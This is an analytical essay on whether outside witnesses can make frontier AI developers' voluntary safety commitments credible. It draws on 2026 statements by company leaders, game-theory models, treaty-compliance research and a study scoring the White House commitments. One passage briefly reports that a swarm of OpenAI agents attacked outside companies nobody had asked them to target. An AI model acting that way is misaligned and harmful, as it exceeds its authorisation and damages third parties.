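# Can outside witnesses make AI developers' voluntary safety commitments credible?

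## The promises, the rivals who make them and three kinds of outside witness

Voluntary safety commitments are public promises that AI companies make about how they will test, secure or slow their work, where no law obliges them to promise anything. The weightiest ones come from frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. A frontier model, as Cheng (2026) puts it in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, is a large general-purpose system that can handle the most complex tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI arm (formerly xAI) all build them. Each company can make promises singly, usually in a safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies have also made promises together. The main joint ones, in order, are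 these:

- July 2023, the White House commitments: seven US companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight undertakings, according to the law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), including security testing before release.
- May 2024, the Seoul commitments: sixteen companies from the US, China, the Middle East and elsewhere told the British and South Korean governments that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, as the UK government announced at the time.
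- September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

A voluntary safety commitment is credible when rivals and the public have good reason to believe the company will keep it. They have such a reason if keeping the commitment visibly benefits the company, or if a breach would be discovered and would hurt the company. An outside witness is any third party that attests to, tracks or checks a commitment. Witnesses mostly affect how likely a breach is to be discovered and how much it then hurts the company.

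### Why rivals find it hard to slow down

A developer that holds a model back for two more months of testing can lose customers, staff and investors to competitors that do not wait, and the public gets much of the benefit only if those competitors wait too. So a company may sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still refuse to go first. It also cannot see into its rivals' data centres, so it cannot check their assurances for itself. The sums at stake in the autumn of 2026 were large. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described how it could reach a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly seeking private funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion.

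In July 2026, more than a thousand people who work inside these companies publicly described the same bind. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement they signed, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It says that society may need the option to buy time, but that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

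The request was narrower than much of the commentary on it. The signers wanted a working brake on AI development and took no position on whether to use it now. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed this distinction in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), and it probably explains how people with quite different views of the danger could sign the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, but SpaceX's AI arm was notably absent. Mowshowitz also cites a rough tally by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with LinkedIn headcounts: 546 at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9%). These are small shares of the workforce, but many of the signers are senior. Signing did not commit any company to do anything.

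John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said when he signed the letter that he hoped it would establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. It may have done so. Common knowledge is stronger than agreement because everyone holds the view and knows that the others hold it too. A company that privately favours a slower pace can do little about it until it and its rivals know each other's preferences. Schulman added that he would like the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

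Seven weeks later, on Saturday 12 September, the heads of the companies made their own statements, which Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. About an hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI arm, quoted the essay and wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed working through.

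Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for the change of heart. AI had begun to speed up work on the next generation of AI, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He called the evaluators the key to making any promise about pace verifiable.

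Four endorsements in nine hours is striking because these men rarely agree, but it is weak evidence of future conduct. Berkowitz remarked that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" meant, and until they do, no outsider can say whether a company has kept its word. The declarations reduced doubt about whether rivals wanted to slow down at all, but not about whether a rival would do so once it had a lead to protect.

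### The objection from China, and Sacks's dare

The most common reply was that a slowdown would give someone else the lead. Berkowitz found nobody in China having a similar change of heart, and several prominent people in Silicon Valley argued that Saturday that adversaries without the same qualms would catch up. Amodei conceded much of this. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead their Chinese competitors, and that slowing any further would create a serious national security risk.

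The objection shows a limit on what outside witnesses can do. Inspectors working inside OpenAI and Anthropic could resolve many of the two companies' suspicions about each other, but they couldn't report on a developer that never let them in. Of the three joint promises, only Seoul's had a Chinese signatory, and the coordination between governments that Amodei hopes for would need a different kind of check.

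David Sacks pressed from the other side late on the same Saturday, daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for government. Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and then co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. If the companies did not slow down, he wrote, everyone would know that the talk had been a bid for "regulatory capture" (rules that protect the companies already on top) or "an election-season psyop". Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he told the two companies that they *are* the frontier, so the easiest course was to "agree not to build it". He rejected the antitrust waiver that Amodei wanted for talks between competitors, saying it would let them "form a cartel", and also rejected an approval process that would override product liability.

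Sacks has a point, since nothing prevents a single company from slowing its own work. Altman conceded this when he said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. But the dare leaves out the harder problem of getting competitors to agree. Antitrust lawyers worry about agreements between competitors to hold back a product, and Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Each party to such an agreement would also need grounds to believe the other.

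The words "we'll know" pose a further difficulty because the public sees when a company releases a model, but not how fast its internal research moves or how capable its unreleased models are. A company could space out its launches while racing ahead internally, and Sacks couldn't distinguish that from restraint. His test of sincerity therefore needs someone with inside access to judge whether a company has passed. He seems to accept this in principle. In an interview with Bloomberg two days later, he called transparency and audit standards a good idea, provided that the auditors are truly independent of every AI company, according to *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

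### Countersigners, trackers and verifiers

People use "third party" for outsiders who do very different jobs, and much of the argument over whether they help comes from treating those jobs as the same.

A countersigner receives a promise and puts its own name to it, but doesn't necessarily check anything afterwards. The White House did this in September 2026, when it lent its name to the accord and Trump sat at the table with the companies' leaders and praised their "tremendous self-policing". Governments also received the 2023 and 2024 promises. A countersigned promise is made to someone the company would rather not embarrass or anger, but countersigning doesn't let that party see what the company does next. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Both descriptions fit an accord whose force depends on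 what the White House does later.

A tracker judges compliance from public information and publishes the result. On a small scale, the newsletter writer Brittney Ball has graded AI companies every Wednesday since January 2026 on whether their documentation is complete as well as long. Academic researchers have scored the joint commitments on a larger scale. Trackers need nobody's permission, so they are cheap to run and hard to silence, but they depend on what companies disclose. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes a concession from Amodei's essay that although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A tracker can notice that a page is missing but is much less likely to notice that one is misleading.

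A verifier gets non-public access in order to check. Amodei's example was METR, which tests frontier models and investigates incidents. He proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, verifiers whose staff work inside the company for weeks or months with access to its internal systems. He compared them to the bank supervisors who sometimes sit among a bank's own employees. Anthropic pledged to immediately admit such evaluators, and Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by November they had begun working with the company.

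A verifier with inside access depends on the company for its badge and laptop, and outsiders have to trust a report whose basis they cannot inspect. Sacks questioned METR's independence in the same post as his dare. Whether or not he was right, a verifier that rivals distrust adds little credibility, however good its work. A verifier that looks in the wrong place can do harm by creating false assurance, which is confidence based on a check too weak to find a breach.

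One institution can hold more than one of these roles. The British government received the Seoul promises as a countersigner. It had also set up an AI Safety Institute, and at the earlier Bletchley summit four major developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release, which would have made the institute a verifier. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet provided access by late April 2024. Until they did, the institute had a verifier's mandate but could see only as much of those three companies as a tracker could.

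### Measuring compliance, raising it, and whether the promise was any good

The Politico report measured compliance and found that one developer had done what it said and three had not, or not yet. That count does not show whether the report pushed any of the three to open its systems. A witness can be accurate and still change nothing if the company does not mind the publicity and nobody else acts on the findings.

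The reverse also happens. A company that expects an inspection may fix a fault beforehand, and then the inspector has raised compliance even if she would have missed the fault. The company acts on its own estimate of the detection probability (the chance that a breach, if it happens, is found and reported), and that estimate can be too high or too low. A witness's skill at measuring can therefore be better or worse than its effect on behaviour suggests, so a study of one is poor evidence about the other.

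Whether the promise was worth keeping is separate again, and Amodei's essay contains a good illustration. Campaigners called for a pause in AI development in 2023. He thinks the idea made little sense then, because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Suppose the companies had promised that pause, and suppose inspectors had confirmed that every one of them kept it. On his account, full compliance would have bought very little safety. (One can dispute his view of 2023. The logic holds regardless.)

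Loose wording produces the same result less visibly. The Seoul signatories promised not to deploy a model whose risks they could not "sufficiently" mitigate. If each company decides what is sufficient, it can keep that promise without changing any decision, and a witness can accurately report full compliance. Readers therefore need the text of the commitment to interpret a high score.

### What would show that a witness made a difference

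To show that a witness raised compliance, one has to know what the company would have done without it. The usual methods are to compare similar companies or promises with and without a witness, or to compare the same company before and after the witness arrived. Without such a comparison, high compliance could reflect a selection effect, in which the companies that signed up or let a witness in would have behaved that way anyway.

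There is very little of either in AI. A government backed each of the three joint promises, so there is no comparable set that the same companies made to nobody in particular. The numbers are also very small. Seven companies signed in 2023, sixteen initially signed in Seoul, and six signed in 2026, with several signing more than once.

Before-and-after comparisons can't easily isolate the evaluators' effect because so much else happened around the same time. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies, over a thousand employees signed a public letter, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning, members of Congress demanded action ahead of the midterm elections, and embedded evaluators started work. If Anthropic's conduct improved over those months, any of these might be the cause. Amodei presented the evaluators as part of a broader push to redouble the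 company's safety work, so even a clear improvement from the day they arrived could be due to either the evaluators or the rest of that push.

A staggered start might help a little. If one developer admits evaluators months before another, researchers can compare the two in the interval, though the one that volunteered first was probably already more careful. A better design would compare the promises that evaluators check with those they don't check within a single company, as long as someone outside the company chose which ones to check. The best design would assign inspectors at random. Researchers have done this with factory auditors, where one regulator oversees hundreds of plants, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and for now each decides for itself whom to let in.

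## What theory says a witness without power to punish can change

There are few AI developers to compare, so any judgment of outside witnesses has to rest partly on theory. A witness to a voluntary AI commitment can publish what it finds but can't fine a developer or switch off its computers, so its effect depends on how customers, staff, rivals and governments react. Economists and political scientists have studied similar arrangements for decades, mostly among traders and in treaties. They usually start from very simple games with invented payoffs, so only the general pattern of the results applies to real companies.

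### One developer and the cost of exposure

Suppose a developer has promised to run an expensive safety test before every release. Secretly skipping the test would be worth g to the developer. If the breach came out, it would lose customers, staff and goodwill worth L. A witness catches and reports a breach with probability p, but mistakenly accuses an innocent developer with probability f.

A developer that breaks the promise can expect g − pL. One that keeps it can expect −fL, because a false accusation hurts as much as a true one. So keeping the promise pays if

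(p − f)L ≥ g.

Let g = 10, L = 40 and f = 0.05. If the witness catches one breach in five (p = 0.2), the left side is (0.2 − 0.05) × 40 = 6, which is less than 10, so the developer cheats. If the witness catches half of all breaches (p = 0.5), the left side is 18 and the developer keeps its word. The threshold is p = 0.3, so raising p from 0.05 to 0.25 would not change this developer's conduct, even though the witness would catch five times as many breaches.

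The witness doesn't control L, the company's loss from exposure. If that loss were only 8, even a perfect witness would fail, since 8 is less than 10. If it were 70, the weak witness with p = 0.2 would be enough. A countersigner mainly raises L, while trackers and verifiers mainly raise p. A redaction right (a company's contractual power to remove material from a verifier's published report) lowers p no matter how thorough the inspection was, because a finding that nobody reads does the company no harm. Raising p usually means letting the inspector see more, which conflicts with secrecy, a familiar problem in arms control.

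False accusations weaken deterrence because a developer that expects to be blamed anyway has less reason to keep its promises. If the witness accuses a developer that broke its promise with probability p = 0.5, deterrence fails once f, the probability of accusing one that kept its promise, rises above 0.25. A critic who denounces every company after every release has p = 1 and f = 1, and so deters nobody. Vague promises make false accusations more likely, since a witness who has to guess how much testing was "sufficient" will sometimes accuse a company that honestly thought it had done enough.

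### Two rivals in a single round

The developer above faced only its own temptation to break its promise. Now suppose it has a rival, both have promised to slow down, and each must decide whether to keep its promise without knowing what the other will do. T is what a company earns by breaking its promise while its rival keeps its own. Each cell lists the developer's payoff first.

| | Rival keeps | Rival breaks |
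|---|---|---|
| **Developer keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| **Developer breaks** | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the developer thinks its rival will keep the promise with probability q, keeping it is worth 3q on average and breaking it is worth Tq + (1 − q).

If T is 2, breaking the promise is worth 1 + q, so keeping it is at least as good once q reaches 0.5. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither company wants to cheat a partner that keeps its word, but each fears being the only one that does. Two trusting companies both keep the promise and earn 3 each, while two suspicious companies both break it, confirming each other's suspicions, and earn 1 each.

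A witness can change a developer's choice here even if nobody punishes anyone. Suppose the developer is 40% confident that its rival is keeping its promise. Before the developer chooses, a witness with a 5% false alarm rate (f = 0.05) inspects the rival and finds nothing wrong. If the witness catches half of all breaches, then by Bayes' rule the developer's confidence should rise to 0.38/(0.38 + 0.30), or 56%, which is enough to make keeping its own promise worthwhile. If the witness catches only one in five, confidence should rise to 0.38/(0.38 + 0.48), or 44%, which is too low. A developer that mistook the weak witness for the strong one would be falsely assured and keep its promise when the odds didn't justify it.

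Now let T be 4. Breaking the promise is worth 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q, which is always 1 more than keeping it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round no report can make keeping the promise the better choice. Even if the developer knew for certain that its rival was keeping the promise, it would earn 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it.

It is hard to say which game AI developers are playing. In September 2026 the heads of several of them talked as though they were in an assurance game, willing to slow down if the others would. A chief executive who fears that racing could end in catastrophe would also put T fairly low, since the catastrophe would hit the winner too. But if a lead of a few months let one company automate its research and stay ahead for good, T could be enormous. T may also grow as models get closer to automating research, so a witness that is good enough one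 year might not be the next.

### Rivals who meet again

Developers release models repeatedly, so a company that cheats today may be worse off later. Suppose the two rivals play the prisoner's dilemma (T = 4) repeatedly. Both keep the promise until the witness reports a breach, and then both break it in every later round. Suppose also that neither can tell from its own results that the other has cheated, so only the witness can reveal a breach, and that the witness makes no false accusations.

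The discount factor, δ, is how much a company values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. It lies between 0 and 1. A company that keeps the promise forever gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A company that cheats once gets 4 immediately. With probability p the witness reports the breach and the company earns 1 in every later round. With probability 1 − p nobody notices, and it goes on earning 3. Keeping the promise therefore pays if

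3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ[p/(1 − δ) + 3(1 − p)/(1 − δ)].

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 4 − δ − 2pδ, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2p).

Cheating in every round until caught leads to the same threshold. With a perfect witness, p = 1, the companies cooperate if δ is at least 1/3. With p = 0.25, δ must be at least 2/3. With no witness the threshold is 1, which no company that discounts the future can meet. In this model, the witness makes cooperation possible without punishing anyone, because the rivals punish the cheater.

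For AI developers, δ has to account for the chance that the next round will matter. A company that sees a 50% chance of the race being decided before then has a δ of at most 0.5, and will cooperate only if the witness catches at least half of all breaches. If δ is below 1/3, even a witness who catches every breach is not enough. Many people in the industry expect decisive developments within a few years, which is probably the biggest weakness of the repeated-game argument when applied to AI developers.

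If the witness catches every breach but reports it one round late, the cheat collects 4 twice and the threshold rises from 0.33 to about 0.58. False reports also raise the threshold. If a false report ends cooperation with probability f in each round, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + 2p − 3f). With p = 0.25 and f = 0.05, that is 0.74 instead of 0.67, and cooperation lasts only about twenty rounds on average even if nobody cheats.

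The punishment is also awkward because both companies go back to racing, and the public shares the risk. Both would do better to forgive each other and start afresh, but if they expect forgiveness, the threat deters neither. A better arrangement would let the company that broke the agreement make amends by accepting a penalty, and the agreement would then continue.

### A record-keeper without force

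Repeated games of this kind shaped much of the research on international institutions from the mid-1980s. Scholars argued that institutions supply information about who is complying, but Dai pointed out that these scholars made little effort to specify how. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) worked out one possible mechanism in detail. It examined the law merchant, the commercial law that medieval traders developed for themselves, and the private judges who applied it.

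Their model draws on the Champagne fairs, the centre of European commerce in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries. Merchants there often promised each other to deliver goods or pay later. A merchant could break a promise, go home and never return, and the fairs' judges had little power over someone who lived far away. This raises the question of why merchants used the judges at all.

In the model, traders meet a new partner in every round and never the same one twice. An honest trade earns each of them 1. Cheating an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and leaves the victim with a loss. If traders know how their partners behaved last time, honesty can survive even though no pair ever meets again, because the next partner will punish a cheat. If they know nothing about their partners' past, everyone cheats every time. The judge supplies just enough information to get from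 the bad outcome to the good one. Each round goes like this:

1. Before trading, each trader can pay a fee Q to ask the judge whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade, honestly or otherwise.
3. A cheated trader can complain, at a cost C, but only if he made the inquiry first.
4. The judge, who is honest and never mistaken in the basic version, awards damages J if the complaint is valid.
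5. The cheat pays or refuses. Nobody can force him.
6. If he refuses, the judge puts the unpaid judgment on a permanent record.

Traders then refuse to deal honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment or who didn't make the inquiry. Let K be what paying the damages really costs the cheat, including anything lost in the transfer. Everyone stays honest if three conditions hold:

- K ≥ α − 1, so that cheating and then paying up is no better than honest trade.
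- J ≥ C, so that victims find it worth complaining.
- K ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ), so that a cheat would rather pay than lose all his future trade.

The conditions are in tension, since the penalty has to be large enough to deter cheating and small enough that the cheat will pay it. They can still hold in quite hostile circumstances. Milgrom and colleagues give an example in which cheating earns seven times the profit from honest trade, an inquiry costs a third of that honest profit, a complaint costs three times the honest profit, and half of any damages is lost before it reaches the victim. The penalty must then cost the cheat at least 7 − 1 = 6 times the honest profit. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, his future trade is worth (2/3) × 0.9/0.1 = 6 times the honest profit, which is just enough to make him pay.

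Only traders who inquire about a partner's record may complain if things go wrong, which gives each trader his own reason to inquire. Without this rule, traders would skip the expense, even though inquiries help everyone else by making cheating less profitable. When the system works, nobody cheats or pays damages, and the only running cost is the fee for inquiries.

Milgrom and colleagues also considered a crooked judge who threatens to invent an unpaid judgment unless a trader pays a bribe. They showed that traders can have good reason to refuse, and that the judge then loses fees by making the threat. They admitted that it looked harder to prevent a trader who does have an unpaid judgment from bribing the judge to hide it. This second case is more worrying for AI, and is one reason it matters who pays the auditor.

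The model's account of the fairs is open to challenge. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced contracts there, rather than a private system of judges. Even Milgrom and colleagues mention that the fairs' operators controlled entry and locked up merchants caught cheating there. So the fairs are poor evidence that record-keeping alone was ever enough. The mathematics still shows what a record-keeper without power to punish would need to succeed.

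### Merchants and AI developers compared

There are so few AI companies that everyone in the industry would remember who did what without a judge's help, but they don't have the facts to remember. A merchant who opens a bale of bad cloth knows that his supplier has cheated him, whereas a developer can't see that its rival skipped a test, and the public may feel the effects years later or never. Because no complaint arrives, a witness in AI has to go and look. The nearest thing to a complainant is an employee who knows what happened. For employees C is high, since complaining could end their careers and nobody awards them damages to make up for it.

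It is also doubtful that customers would consult the record. The merchant inquired about his partner because he would be the victim if the partner cheated. A company choosing a model to answer its customers' emails bears almost none of the risk that the same model will help somebody build a weapon, so it has little reason to look up the developer's safety record. The medieval remedy was to tie the inquiry to something the buyer wanted anyway. Insurers could refuse to cover businesses that rely on a developer with an unresolved breach, or governments could refuse to give that developer contracts. Either measure would work by adding a sanction to the record, and someone would have to decide to impose it.

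The companies' joint promises also have no equivalent of J, because they don't say how a developer that breaks its word can make amends. It could delay the release, repeat the tests or publish what went wrong, but the promise would have to specify this beforehand. Otherwise, a company in breach faces lasting damage to its reputation whatever it does, and has less reason to admit the breach or repair it.

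Exclusion is also harder, because a business that has built its products on one of six developers can't easily drop it, whereas a merchant could shun one cheat and find plenty of other partners. Developers outside the arrangement also weaken it, since customers who leave a developer over its safety record might go to one that made no promises. Milgrom and colleagues noted a similar problem for smaller fairs, which would have struggled to compete with Champagne because merchants could cheat at them once and return to Champagne in good standing.

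Rivals are much more likely than customers to read the record, because they have the expertise to understand it and a lot to lose if a competitor is cheating. But their main way of responding is to race again, so the situation is still a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation depends on the players expecting a long future together.

### Unwilling or unable?

All these games treat a breach as a choice. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments rarely set out to break a treaty. More often, it says, the wording is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to do what it promised, or the change takes time. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half of the members had fully complied with the requirement to report how much they consumed. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't collect the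 data without technical help, and threatening them would have achieved little.

Chayes and Chayes also thought that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance. American drivers routinely go about ten miles an hour over the limit on interstate highways, and the police tolerate it. Even a serious breach need not end an agreement. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although its treaty with the US on missile defences required early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outwards. The treaty stayed in force during the years the two governments argued about it, and the Soviets eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

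On this view, witnesses are useful because they clear up misunderstandings and show who needs help. In later work the Chayeses added that a high probability of discovery would deter even a deliberate cheat, regardless of sanctions, because it reduces the cheat's expected gain. In the one-developer model, if exposure cancels the developer's gain of 10 but adds no penalty, cheating is still worth 5 on average at p = 0.5, so the developer cheats. Without a further penalty, discovery deters only if attempting to cheat has a cost, for instance if hiding the breach would cost more than 5.

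Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with treaties, but thought the Chayeses and their allies had drawn the wrong lesson from this. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done harm. She counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds no more than in a district without cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces. States similarly choose their treaties, so keeping an easy promise is little evidence that a state would keep a hard one.

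On this account, the punishment needed to make a promise hold depends on the promise's depth, meaning how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. Deeper promises need heavier punishment because they make cheating more tempting. Downs and colleagues give an example of two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. With a discount factor of 0.95, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if a breach brings two rounds of retaliation. No treaty that cuts tariffs by more than about 37% would hold, even if retaliation lasted forever.

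Their best evidence on transparency concerns oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit or more. Then regulators required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect, though the tanks were expensive. An inspector in port can see whether a ship has the right tanks far more easily than anyone can see what it discharges in mid-ocean. But ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its owner some $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues concluded that the new rules needed both easy inspection and the power to detain ships. The case is also a good argument for writing AI promises about things an outsider can check.

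The Krasnoyarsk radar fits their view about as well as it fits the Chayeses'. The Soviets gave way after the US had tied progress on future arms agreements to the radar, so exposure carried a penalty.

Neither side can settle the argument by counting breaches. Chayes and Chayes said that nobody could test their claim that states tend to comply, and defended it as a helpful assumption. In AI, both accounts are plausible at once. A developer may fail to carry out a promised test because nobody yet knows how to run it well, and a witness can help by saying so. A developer may also have chosen a vague promise because it was easy to keep. The Chayeses would expect vague wording to produce honest disagreements, while Downs and colleagues would ask why the company chose it. Clearer standards and technical help would fix honest failures but do little about deliberate cheating, and reducing that requires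 a higher (p − f)L.

### Who signs in the first place

Companies, like states, also choose whether to sign at all. The best-known dispute about this choice concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. States that accept it promise, among other things, not to restrict payments abroad for current transactions such as imports. In data on up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, signatories had such restrictions in about 26% of the years observed and non-signatories in about 76%. This large gap may overstate the promise's effect, because states chose whether to sign.

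Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, compared countries that signed with countries that did not, allowing for their economic circumstances, and found that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that most of this was a selection effect, as in a drug trial where patients decide whether to take the drug. The IMF encourages countries to sign once they are ready, and the clearest sign of readiness is that they have already dropped their restrictions. Among countries that went on to sign, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before signing. Restrictions were least common in the year of signing and became slightly more common afterwards.

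Some of what makes a government sign, such as a sincere belief in open markets, doesn't appear in any dataset. When von Stein used a statistical model that allowed for such hidden causes, the estimated effect of signing fell from 27 points to 13 for countries in the second year since their last restriction. For countries that had gone longer without restrictions, the effect almost disappeared. She concluded that the legal promise itself had little effect.

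Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. If breaking a promise has serious consequences, only governments that expect to keep it will sign, so we should expect a selection effect when promises bind. They also argued that a country may clean up its policies before signing because it intends to sign, in which case the treaty is partly responsible for the change. Von Stein had anticipated this point and answered that countries which eventually signed had behaved differently from the rest long before signing, and that a government worried about its reputation would hardly relax straight after signing.

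Simmons and Hopkins seem to have had the stronger statistical argument. They showed that one of von Stein's variables predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes estimates from that kind of model unreliable. When they re-ran her model without the correction for hidden causes, the effect in the second year rose only from about 13 points to 16, so most of the gap between 13 and 27 came from other choices, chiefly how each model handled the passage of time. They also matched signatories with similar non-signatories and found an effect close to the original one.

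The two sides had 3,100 yearly observations and still disagreed by a factor of two. The White House accord has only six signatories, too few for any statistical method to separate screening from constraint. Watching what signatories do when they have a strong reason to break their promise would be more informative. Simmons and Hopkins expect a public commitment to matter most when a government that meant to comply is tempted to stop. For an AI developer, that temptation might come when a rival releases a better model before the promised tests are finished.

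## How published AI commitments were scored

Most figures on whether AI companies keep their voluntary commitments come from trackers, which have scored the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the companies' own safety frameworks. Many of these scores mainly measure how much the companies chose to publish, though readers often take them for compliance rates.

### Turning eight promises into thirty questions

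The most thorough attempt, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all sixteen signatories of the White House commitments on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. Seven companies signed originally, eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The three-page White House text gives no test for whether a company has kept its word, so the researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. A company got 1 on an indicator if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator required, and 0 otherwise, which made 480 scores.

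The researchers counted only material that the companies had published themselves, so leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not affect the scores. They read each company's main documents, then ran a standard query for every company and indicator through Perplexity, an AI search engine, to catch anything they had missed. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, with a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled disagreements.

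One indicator covered external red-teaming, in which outsiders deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. The companies had promised a detailed red-teaming programme, drawing on independent experts, for all major releases of new models within the commitments' scope. To earn the point, a company had to describe a structured exercise devoted to external red-teaming, explain what the outsiders did, and distinguish their work from internal testing. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, was not enough.

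Eight companies passed. OpenAI had set up a network of outside experts to test its models, and Anthropic described its work with external biosecurity specialists. Adobe failed because it cited only its work with security researchers, including a bug bounty. Microsoft got 0 because it described building external red-teaming capacity but did not make clear whether outsiders had tested its models. Inflection AI also got 0 because it mentioned commissioning outside experts but gave no details. Each decision changed a company's total by 3.3 percentage points.

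Some of the scoring decisions look inconsistent. Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI passed because they had taken part in a single event in 2023, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, although the promise covered all major releases. Salesforce, which may well have done more external testing than Stability AI, failed because the researchers could not tell how structured its two external exercises were.

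### An average of 53%

The published conference paper by Wang and colleagues gives an average score of 53.3% in its main text, or 256 of 480 possible points. (The abstract gives 54% in the paper itself, 52% on the publisher's page, and 53% in the preprint.) OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. Average scores for the eight commitments varied more than one might expect, given that the same companies had made them all in the same document.

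| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% (17% in the abstract) |

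The watermarking score is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and the researchers gave them the points by default. Excluding every indicator that did not apply to a company would lower the overall average to just under 50%.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. The companies had promised to store them securely, limit access to staff who needed it, and set up programmes to detect insider threats. The average score for these promises is 17% in the abstract, with eleven of the sixteen companies on zero, but 22.9% in the results section. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis firm that does not appear to build frontier models. It gets all three points by default in the detailed scores but none in the headline figure. Counting those points raises the total from 8 of 48 to 11 and leaves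 ten companies on zero instead of eleven. Either way, no company with its own weights to protect got full marks, and only Anthropic reported having an insider-risk programme.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already a better fit for the early signatories' ordinary business. That would be a selection effect like the one von Stein suspected among countries that signed the IMF's rules. Inflection AI's score slightly supports this view, because the company signed in July but scored only 36.7%. The other six early signatories all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, a safety association of leading developers, and averaged 74.4%.

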